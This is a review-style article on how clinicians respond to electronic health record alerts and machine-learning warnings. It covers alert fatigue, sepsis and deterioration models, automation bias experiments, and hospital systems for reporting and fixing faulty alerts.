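Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge that went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures.

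Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they tracked the target less accurately during silent periods than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. They also detected failures less well than students with no alarm.

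Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. They suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms lower trust in the whole system. But the groups had only seven or eight students each, and Manzey and colleagues note that other experiments have found compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting the system when it is silent) to be independent. The conclusion is also about performance in a game where a miss had little consequence. In a hospital, a missed case of sepsis can be fatal, and weaker reliance might help, since clinicians will keep looking for the cases the system misses.

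### Do responses fall over time?

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) provides the best-known evidence for desensitization. It followed 178 physicians whose software told them when a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. The physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first. Their response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks, to about 35% after 36 weeks.

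Repetition alone may not explain this decline. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports 907 alerts in total, or about five per physician in eight months. Physicians may have learned that the alerts often flagged unsuitable patients, or they may already have referred the patients who were interested.

Even if desensitization is rare, repeating an alert may achieve little. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a heart-failure trial that recruited patients through alerts to their clinicians. In the trial, 216 clinicians received 1,191 enrollment alerts and enrolled 23 patients from 145 eligible admissions. Successful enrollments came after a median of two alerts. The median across all patients was 12 until the investigators changed the protocol and halved it. On days when physicians saw one of these alerts, they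 also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones.

The New York result is weak evidence against desensitization, because clinicians there were already receiving over 4,000 reminders a year. They may have been paying little attention to reminders before the new ones appeared, so their response to the new ones would have been low from the start. Some of the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed in Australia described becoming desensitized. A mistake or a change of role could make them read alerts carefully again, but the old habit tended to return. One said that color and font made no difference after an alert had appeared 20 times in a day.

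There is very little evidence about longer periods. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, sorted 67 hospital studies by how long the software had been running. Concerns about the accuracy of the data behind the recommendations rarely appeared before the seventh month. In studies conducted two to five years after launch, clinicians often weighed recommendations against their own judgment and rejected those that didn't fit. Reports of workarounds came mostly from systems over five years old. This pattern looks more like learning than fading attention. However, few studies followed one system over time, so the review mostly compares different systems at different ages. Almost half the studies took place in the first six months after launch, and none examined how new clinicians take up a system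 already in place.

### Timing, role and workflow

The Australian doctors seldom blamed the total number of alerts. They complained about alerts that were irrelevant or repetitive, or that arrived as many as ten at a time. Timing also mattered a great deal. An alert about a patient's resuscitation plan might appear when the doctor opened the chart to do something else, and the doctor would dismiss it even though the plan did need updating. In terms of the model, the alert was correct but acting on it was burdensome at that moment. Fatigue was worse on ward rounds and on after-hours shifts covering several wards, when doctors also had to deal with pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages.

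The benefit doctors saw in an alert depended partly on whether they felt responsible for the outcome. One doctor was grateful for alerts about discharge medications because they would be personally and legally responsible for a mistake. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume that someone else would deal with it. Doctors entering a drug on a senior colleague's instructions clicked through the warnings because the decision was not theirs. New doctors also learned from watching visibly annoyed colleagues dismiss alerts. In New York, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, but still accepted fewer than 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology.

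*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine interview, focus-group and survey studies of general practitioners in five countries. The doctors similarly complained of interruptions, too many reminders and advice that ignored what they knew about the patient. But they valued reminders as reassurance that they had not missed anything important, especially when they were busy.

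Irrelevant alerts can also damage trust in useful ones. Some of the Australian doctors had become suspicious of alerts in general after seeing many that didn't apply to their patients. The cost-benefit model assumes that clinicians judge each type of alert separately, so poor accuracy does more harm here than the model predicts.

One doctor told Newton and colleagues that, because the hospital's alerts were not effective, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey asking clinicians how tired they are of alerts would record this as a good result. The measure that Ray and colleagues propose, a sustained fall in appropriate responses, could also miss the problem, because a clinician who has never expected anything from the alerts has no higher baseline to fall from.

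## How do clinicians respond to warnings from machine-learning models, and what if they disagree?

Clinicians respond to some machine-learning warnings far more often than they accept drug alerts. At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, they evaluated 89% of the alerts from one sepsis model. But among the evaluated patients who had sepsis, they rejected the alert for 29%. In experiments, clinicians also often follow a model when it is wrong. Whether patients benefit seems to depend at least as much on who receives a warning and what they do about it as on the model's accuracy.

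### Two sepsis models in 2021

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis (67% of all cases). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so clinicians would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

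Epic had reported much better accuracy. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside tests of the first version of the model in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at hospitals where sepsis was more common.

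In a later Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when it used only data recorded before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). A doctor who suspects an infection orders tests and drugs, and those orders become part of the data the model uses. The model can then score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion. The doctor may reasonably dismiss a correct alert because they already suspect the infection.

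Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first was a regression with the same fixed weights at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second combines many decision trees, trains on each hospital's own data, and uses a current clinical definition of sepsis. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the model that hospitals use now. In the four-system test described earlier, Wong and colleagues found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, but they advise hospitals to test the model locally and to silence repeated alerts.

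The Johns Hopkins system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), was better received. Henry and colleagues recorded what clinicians did with its alerts between April 2018 and March 2020. The alerts are passive, appearing as an icon in the clinician's patient list. A physician or advanced practice provider who clicks the icon sees the factors behind the alert and can record whether they think the patient has sepsis. The table follows patient encounters through the system, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

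| Step | All encounters | With sepsis | Without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened by TREWS | 469,419 | 9,805 | 459,614 |
| Flagged | 31,591 | 8,033 | 23,558 |
| Evaluated by a clinician | 28,243 | 7,603 | 20,640 |
| Confirmed as sepsis | 10,644 | 5,388 | 5,256 |

Clinicians evaluated 89% of the flagged encounters, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. In earlier studies of decision support, clinicians typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

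These figures make it possible to compare responses to correct and false alerts, which most override studies do not allow. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients with sepsis and 25% of those for patients without it. Their judgment therefore added information, since about a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis but half of the confirmed ones did. However, clinicians also evaluated 2,215 encounters with sepsis without confirming the alert, in addition to the 1,772 that TREWS failed to flag. About one in eight dismissals was for a patient with sepsis, which matters if a hospital wants to use dismissals as training data.

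Not all of those 2,215 were mistakes. In TREWS, clinicians recorded whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it later. Clinicians may also have treated patients without updating their answer. But the researchers later identified sepsis partly from orders that indicated a suspected infection. A clinician who confirmed an alert was more likely to place such orders, so the method probably makes clinicians look somewhat more accurate than they were.

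### Who evaluated the alerts, and which correct ones they dismissed

Clinicians' characteristics predicted prompt evaluation better than patients' characteristics did. Among patients with sepsis, clinicians were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if they worked in the emergency department, and also 22% more likely if they had evaluated another TREWS alert in the past 30 days. Familiarity may encourage use, but some clinicians may already be more willing to use such tools, which would explain why they evaluated both alerts.

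Clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate a TREWS alert promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This effect is much smaller than the 30% drop per extra reminder in the New York clinics, perhaps because TREWS produced few alerts and did not interrupt anyone. A high number of recent alerts was not clearly associated with wrongful dismissal.

Henry and colleagues studied wrongful dismissals among 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had evaluated promptly and who then received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were 28% more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient had at most one of three typical signs: an abnormal temperature, an abnormal white-cell count, and raised lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues). They were also 46% more likely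 to dismiss alerts for patients who were more severely ill in general, and about 20% more likely to dismiss alerts during evening and night shifts. They were less likely to dismiss alerts for patients over 70.

This pattern limits what an early-warning model can achieve. A patient with a fever, a high white-cell count and raised lactate may well get antibiotics without any alert. An alert is more useful when those signs are missing or another illness hides them, but clinicians are more likely to reject it in those cases. Their rejection is understandable, because an alert without the usual signs looks much like a false alarm.

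For patients with sepsis, the adjusted median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or left it unanswered for longer. A second Johns Hopkins study, by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), linked prompt confirmation to an adjusted reduction of 3.3 percentage points in the hospital death rate.

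Neither result proves that the alerts helped. Both studies compare patients whose clinicians agreed with the alert to patients whose clinicians did not, and these groups differed from the start. When sepsis is easy to recognize, clinicians both confirm the alert and start treatment quickly. They are more likely to dismiss alerts for severely ill patients with confusing symptoms, who are also more likely to die with or without an alert. The researchers adjusted for measured differences, but they had no data on the doctor's impression at the bedside.

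The researchers also had a commercial interest. Katharine Henry, Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology. Saria founded the company, and both she and the university hold shares in it. The researchers disclosed these interests, and the university reviewed the arrangement.

In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 Korean study with the same weakness, clinicians on general wards could choose whether to respond to warnings of cardiac arrest, and they acted within 24 hours in 48.4% of 2,906 cases. The study compares patients whose clinicians acted with those whose clinicians did not, so a difference in outcomes could come from the warning or from whatever made clinicians take it seriously.

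### Randomized trials of passive displays

The best evidence that a machine-learning warning can save lives comes from CONCERN, a system that predicts deterioration from the way nurses chart. A worried nurse checks vital signs more often, or in the middle of the night when staff normally let patients sleep. CONCERN turns such patterns into an hourly risk score. In a trial, researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two US health systems to use the score or continue usual care. The score appeared in the chart, and clinicians could click it for details. They did not have to stop and acknowledge it, according to the CODEX Learning Hub's *Editor’s Pick*, an interview about the trial with the nurse researcher Kelly Gleason.

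NEJM Journal Watch reports that hospital deaths were 0.55% in the CONCERN units and 0.95% in the others, or four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. Columbia University led the trial, and its Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a reduction of over 35% in the risk of death among more than 60,000 patients. The raw rates differ by 42%, so the university's figure is presumably adjusted. Stays in the CONCERN units were more than half a day shorter. Patients there were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, which suggests that clinicians acted on the score even though nothing required them to.

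Like the first Epic model, CONCERN detects what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who has just ordered a blood culture gains nothing from an Epic alert based on that order. But a nurse's worry may not reach or persuade the doctor, so a CONCERN score that shows it gives the doctor new information.

Charting habits differ between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit, so the score may not work equally well elsewhere. Gleason also notes that nurses may enter vital signs late on a hectic shift, which could delay a warning when patients are sickest. Nurses who understand the system might also chart more often to signal concern. She thinks this could make the system more effective, although the score would then no longer measure quite what it did in the trial.

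A second randomized trial of a passive display found no benefit. Keim‐Malpass, Ratcliffe, Clark and colleagues at the University of Virginia reported in 2026 on 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward. Some beds had a display of the patient's changing risk, based partly on continuous heart and breathing data. Staff received substantial training, but the trial did not require them to respond to the display in any particular way. Deaths, emergency transfers to intensive care and other serious events did not differ between patients with and without the display.

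Clinicians weakened the comparison by moving 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and the researchers had to stop counting those patients once they moved. Clinicians tended to put sicker patients where the display was on, evidently because they trusted it enough to want it for the patients they worried about. Their trust did not produce a measurable benefit, though the trial may have missed one because the sickest patients were the most likely to drop out of the analysis.

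CONCERN and the Virginia system used different data on different kinds of ward, so we can't tell from the two trials why one worked. The trials show that a passive warning can change care, but displaying accurate information doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Sending the warning to a team that must respond

Other hospitals send the warning to staff whose job is to respond to it. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the patient's record. When the score passes 60, the software sends a message to the phones of the rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to deteriorating patients elsewhere in the hospital. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes rules that hold the message back if the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving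 comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the system's hospitals before and after the rollout. Response teams saw 25.3% of these patients before the rollout and 37.5% after, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 24% lower after the rollout, or 18% lower after adjustment for risk, so part of the improvement seems to reflect a change in the patients.

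The study compared two periods, so Pennic goes too far in writing that it "proved" the alerts reduced deaths. Staff training, greater awareness and alerts in the record arrived at the same time as the phone messages, and the researchers credit the combination. Changes to the hospitals' response teams could also save lives without any model. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), Andy Anderson, the health system's chief medical officer, says the project led the hospitals to standardize those teams and staff them around the clock.

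The size of the effect is another reason for caution. With a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% fall in the odds of death means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Response teams saw an extra 12.2 patients per 100. If those extra visits accounted for the whole improvement, more than one in four would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. Some of the improvement may have come from earlier visits to patients the teams would have seen anyway, and some from changes unrelated to the alerts.

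If the program did save lives, it did so with a mediocre model, the Epic Deterioration Index. Edelson (2024) compared six early-warning scores and found the index among the worst, with an area under the curve of 0.808. A simple score that nurses can add up by hand did slightly better. A hospital may therefore gain more from organizing a reliable response to a mediocre model than from buying a better model.

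*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a stronger design to study the same index in 9,938 patients at another hospital, an academic center. There, an alert prompted nurses and physicians to assess the patient together. The researchers compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These two groups are much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. The combined rate of response-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients just above the threshold.

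This method provides little evidence about patients far from the threshold, and *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* included patients from only four general medicine units. The two studies also define success differently. In the four-unit study, a call to the response team was a bad outcome because the alert was supposed to make it unnecessary, whereas RWJBarnabas wanted more of those calls.

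Sending alerts to a team takes up the team's attention instead of the bedside clinician's. Anderson told Southwick that too many rapid responses distract staff and create needless work, and that the hospitals had adjusted the system to avoid too many or too few alerts. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's deterioration alerts went live in May 2025. An average of 8.7 a day go to a single charge nurse, who can snooze an alert for six hours. One person who sees every alert is also more likely to learn how often they are right than a doctor who sees one a week.

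### A language model that checks the visit

Newer systems use large language models, which can read a clinician's notes and comment on a proposed diagnosis or treatment. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested one called AI Consult in 2025. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the study. AI Consult checks the record at several points in the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read, and red for a serious one, which the clinician must read before continuing but can still reject.

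*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records, in which clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

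At first, clinicians left red warnings unresolved at the end of over a third of visits. That fell to about a fifth after Penda began coaching them and tracking how they used the tool. The proportion of visits that set off a red warning at all also fell, perhaps because clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that caused them. Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because a clinician can clear a warning about a missing detail by recording that detail. An unresolved red warning also isn't necessarily an error, since the clinician may have been right to reject it.

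### Ways of disagreeing

An override log allows only two responses, accepting or rejecting. Clinicians' reasoning is more varied. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud as they treated real past cases of sepsis on a computer. A model recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers saw four patterns:

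- Some clinicians ignored the recommendation and decided as they would have without it.
- Some relied on it, and followed it with little independent checking.
- Some considered it as a whole, then took it or left it after comparing it with their own judgment.
- Some negotiated, following one part of the recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. A clinician might accept the fluid, for instance, but wait to see its effect before starting a vasopressor.

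Explanations generally increased clinicians' confidence in the model, but a clinician who found the model credible could still reject a particular dose it recommended. Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, and a patient can die even after the best available treatment, so there was often no agreed way to judge whether the clinician or the model was right.

A physician who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient, order a lactate test and hold off on antibiotics until the result comes back. Henry and colleagues separate three decisions that a single override rate combines: whether to evaluate the patient, whether to believe the alert, and whether to treat. The physician who orders the lactate test has decided to evaluate the patient but has postponed the other two decisions. If the only options in the software are "sepsis" and "not sepsis", it would record this sensible response as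 a dismissal or as no answer.

Clinicians often disagree because they know something the model does not. *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 German experts, including developers, caregivers' representatives and a physician. One developer warned that a model lacks the context a doctor gets from seeing the patient and asking a few questions. Some of that knowledge is never recorded as a number. It can justify an override, but clinicians can cite it just as easily when they are wrong.

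Explanations are supposed to help clinicians find the source of a disagreement. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them correct predictions of deterioration, each explained by two different methods. In one case, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's own alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. This conflict did not much trouble the clinicians as long as the prediction was accurate. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and expected them to matter less once they had experience with the tool.

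That attitude is reasonable toward a model with a good record, but the clinicians had no such record to rely on, and none of them had used AI-driven decision support. Every prediction in the exercise was correct, whereas at the bedside a clinician doesn't know in advance whether a prediction is accurate, and a strange explanation may be the only visible sign that it is not. Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which explanations raised trust in models that did not deserve it.

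### Following a model that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight. The clearest experiment on it in diagnosis is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

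For some cases, the researchers deliberately biased the model, for example by making it predict heart failure in anyone with a body-mass index of 30 or more. These predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw heat maps that should have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that a model could be biased in this way.

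The harm from the biased predictions was about four times the benefit from the standard ones. By a rough calculation, a model would do more harm than good if over a fifth of its predictions were like the biased ones and the rest were like the standard ones. But these were written cases with no patient to examine, and clinicians probably take more care when someone could be hurt.

Physicians trained to use AI can still do worse when its advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each physician worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73%, while the others scored 85%.

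Clinicians can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 25 of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual references. These physicians scored 76% on difficult cases, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers wrote, scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions, but others probably saw a correct suggestion and kept their own diagnosis.

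### How one clinician can do both

A clinician's response to an alert depends on what they already believe about the patient as well as how much they trust the system, so the same person can reject a correct alert and later accept a false one. These results could therefore come from the same clinicians, rather than from one group that is too trusting and another that is too skeptical.

Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, as in the earlier example. An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and the absence of an alert multiplies them by about 0.21 (0.20 ÷ 0.95). The table shows the results for three patients whose risk the clinician initially judges differently.

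| Clinician's estimate beforehand | After an alert | If there is no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (another illness seems to explain everything) | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2% (no particular view) | 25% | 0.4% |
| 20% (already suspicious) | 80% | 5% |

Under-reliance means adjusting a risk estimate too little in response to the software. A clinician who is sure that pain explains the first patient's fast pulse may dismiss the alert and keep their estimate at 0.5%, when the risk has risen to 7%. Automation bias is the opposite error, such as treating that patient as a confirmed case because the software flagged them. It can also occur without an alert, as when a clinician suspects sepsis in the third patient but relaxes because no alert has appeared, ignoring a 5% risk of a deadly illness.

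The calculation assumes that the alert and the clinician rely on separate evidence, which is rarely entirely true. If the score rose because the clinician ordered a blood culture, the alert partly reflects the clinician's own suspicion and should change their estimate much less. Clinicians who don't know what raised the score can't tell how much to change their estimate, and this is a better argument for explanations than any general effect on trust.

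Clinicians seem likely to under-rely on an alert when they have a firm view of the patient and to over-rely on it when they do not. The TREWS results fit the prediction about under-reliance, since clinicians dismissed more correct alerts when the typical signs were missing or the patient was severely ill in other ways. The results are weaker evidence of over-reliance. Clinicians confirmed 5,256 alerts for patients who turned out not to have sepsis, but many of those clinicians may have suspected sepsis independently. Henry and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics, because they had no good way to do so.

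An average acceptance rate can hide both rejected correct alerts and accepted false ones. Suppose a clinician receives 100 alerts, 25 of them correct, and accepts 25, of which only ten are correct. The clinician's acceptance rate matches the alerts' accuracy, but they have rejected 15 correct alerts and followed 15 false ones. In Lee and See's terms, the clinician's trust is well calibrated overall but has poor resolution. Persuading this clinician to trust the system more would lead them to reject fewer correct alerts but follow more false ones.

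A hospital could measure the two errors separately by asking clinicians for their own estimate before showing them the model's, then checking how the patient fared. It would then no longer count prior agreement as reliance, and it could see whether clinicians' changes of mind were usually for the better. Doing this for every alert would add to the burden that causes alert fatigue, so a random sample would be more practical.

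## How do clinicians report false alarms, and what happens to the reports?

Clinicians can report a false alarm by clicking a feedback button in the alert, if their hospital has added one, or by typing a comment when they override it. They seldom use the button. Clinicians at one large health system clicked it about once in 3,500 alerts, and those at another about once in 34,000. When staff do investigate what clinicians write, they find many broken alert rules and can sometimes fix one within hours. Hospitals have mostly measured the results by counting alerts, so much less is known about whether the fixes make patients safer or clinicians more satisfied.

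### From click to repair

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians give feedback on alerts at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Every alert displays three small faces: smiling, neutral and frowning. Clicking one opens a comment window and passes along the details of the alert and the patient's visit, so the clinician doesn't have to enter them. The software immediately emails any comment, with the clinician's name, to the team that maintains the alerts.

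Someone on the team then opens the patient's chart to check whether the alert should have fired, and whether it reached the right person at the right point in their work. They test the rule, and may ask the clinician for more detail or consult a specialist. Afterwards they try to write back to tell the clinician what they found and what they are doing about it. The reply concerns the rule, not how the patient fared. The team doesn't investigate face ratings submitted without a comment, because a frown could be about the alert or about the record system in general.

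Override comments reach staff more slowly. Each night a program collects the previous day's comments and lists the angry ones, and staff read the list on the next working day.

The faster route proved useful when one of the two health systems accidentally released a faulty alert. The alert was meant to warn anesthesiologists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact with drugs used in anesthesia. Someone had changed the rule to fire for every adult, to make it easier to take a screenshot for a document, and the changed version went live. Negative ratings arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours of the mistake. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient visits. The corrected version appears in about 1.5 visits a day. A report of the fault also came through the help desk, but much later.

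A single override comment exposed another fault. An alert warned anesthesiologists when a patient about to have coronary bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. One clinician typed that the patient had already had one. The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from the rule's list of beta blockers. Adding it cut alerts by 97%, which implies that nearly all had been false.

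At a small community hospital, a clinician complained about an alert that prompted doctors to assign patients to a "primary team". The hospital had no such teams, so the alert fired for every patient. The maintainers turned it off there.

The fourth case involved eight rule-based sepsis alerts. Clinicians complained constantly that their patients did not have sepsis and that they couldn't see why the alerts had fired. The team decided the lack of explanation was the main problem and rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results behind them. Clinicians seemed to prefer the new version, though the evidence is anecdotal. The alerts fired as often as before, so the change removed no false alarms and at most made them quicker to recognize.

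Rubins and colleagues chose these four cases as illustrations and do not report what share of comments led to a fix. Epic has since built a similar feedback tool into its software. VUMC News' *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020) reports that Epic got the idea from Vanderbilt's version.

### How much can a hospital learn from so few reports?

The table shows what clinicians sent in between January 2019 and June 2022.

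| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts displayed | 21,334,937 | 26,127,233 |
| Ratings (faces clicked) | 6,028 (0.03%) | 767 (0.003%) |
| Share of ratings that were negative | 59% | 80% |
| Written comments with a rating | 2,033 (0.009%) | 606 (0.002%) |
| Override comments | 393,444 (1.8%) | 229,826 (0.9%) |

Mass General Brigham had 876 alerts, so each received an average of two to three written comments over more than three years. More than half received no feedback. The feedback can't show whether an alert without complaints is accurate or whether clinicians are dismissing it without reading it.

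The few reports are also far from a random sample. At the average rate, the 2,042 visits affected by the anesthesia mistake would have produced less than one rating, yet several arrived almost at once. Clinicians evidently report absurd alerts much more readily than alerts that are merely wrong most of the time. A hospital can therefore use the reports to detect a broken rule, but not to estimate how often an alert is right (its positive predictive value). To estimate that, or to collect corrections for retraining a model, the hospital would need someone to check a random sample of alerts.

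Override comments are much more common, but most are not complaints about false alarms. Rubins and colleagues classified a random sample of 200 comments, half from each source. In 31%, the alert had fired wrongly or had missed a fact the software couldn't read, such as a verbal agreement with the patient. Another 14% said the alert had gone to the wrong person. In 22%, clinicians explained an exception for their patient, and in 10% they simply complied or supplied the requested information. Only 5% were appreciative.

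Some people typed their passwords into the comment box, and the hospitals now screen these out. Others used the box to pass on clinical information, for example that a patient's metal implant was safe for an MRI scan. The comment never reaches the MRI staff, so the clinician may wrongly believe the staff have been told.

The Mass General Brigham team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments, and up to another half hour on closer clinical review. The team receives roughly 450 comments per working day, so it has about eight seconds to read each one. Rubins and colleagues warn that hospitals with fewer staff may struggle to copy the process.

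Hospitals can collect more reports by putting feedback links in more alerts. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, by Antonescu, Goodman and colleagues, describes a health system that embedded a five-question survey in seven high-priority alerts in July 2024 and received 72 responses by October. It then switched to a simpler tool from its software vendor, covering about 400 alerts, and received 1,956 responses by late March. Responses per alert fell from about ten to five, even though the second period was longer. The most common score was 1 out of 5, and 43% of responses had no score. Even so, a sudden burst of unscored responses led staff to a faulty new alert soon after its launch.

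### Sorting the angry comments

The idea of searching override comments for anger arose after a student researcher reviewing overrides at what is now Mass General Brigham happened to notice that some clinicians sounded furious. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then examined all 120 rules that had received at least ten comments between May 2015 and March 2017. For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

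The reviewer found that 62 rules had fired at least once contrary to their own logic, and 13 more did not account for something important in the chart. These 75 rules made up 27% of the rules active at the time. Counting a rule as broken after a single misfire sets a low threshold, but the researchers regard the figure as a minimum because they did not check rules with fewer than ten comments.

Some of the faults were simple. One rule warned about low or missing potassium results in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. Fixing this reduced the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Clinicians complained, correctly, that another rule called for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, without excluding those who only used it as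 eye drops. Correcting that rule did not significantly reduce alerts.

Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways to decide which rules to check first. Ranking rules by how often clinicians commented on their alerts did worse than chance. Eight of the top 20 rules were faulty, while a random choice would have found about 12. Clinicians probably comment often on some alerts to document a decision rather than to object. Ranking by the share of comments containing angry words, phrases or punctuation found 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A classifier trained on hand-labeled comments found 17, but labeling the comments took much more work, so the hospital kept the word list.

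Override comments can expose rules that have been wrong since they were introduced, which software that looks for sudden changes in the number of alerts can't detect. In more recent work, *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarize override comments, and *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* used ChatGPT to suggest improvements to seven Vanderbilt alerts that people had already reviewed.

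### Clean-up programs

A hospital can also review its alerts without waiting for complaints. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe a Vanderbilt competition to do this, called Clickbusters, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. The volunteers were mostly clinicians trained to build content in the record system. Each chose an alert and followed ten steps, from studying its logic and override comments to testing a new version. They earned more points for burdensome and complicated alerts, and the winners received gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy.

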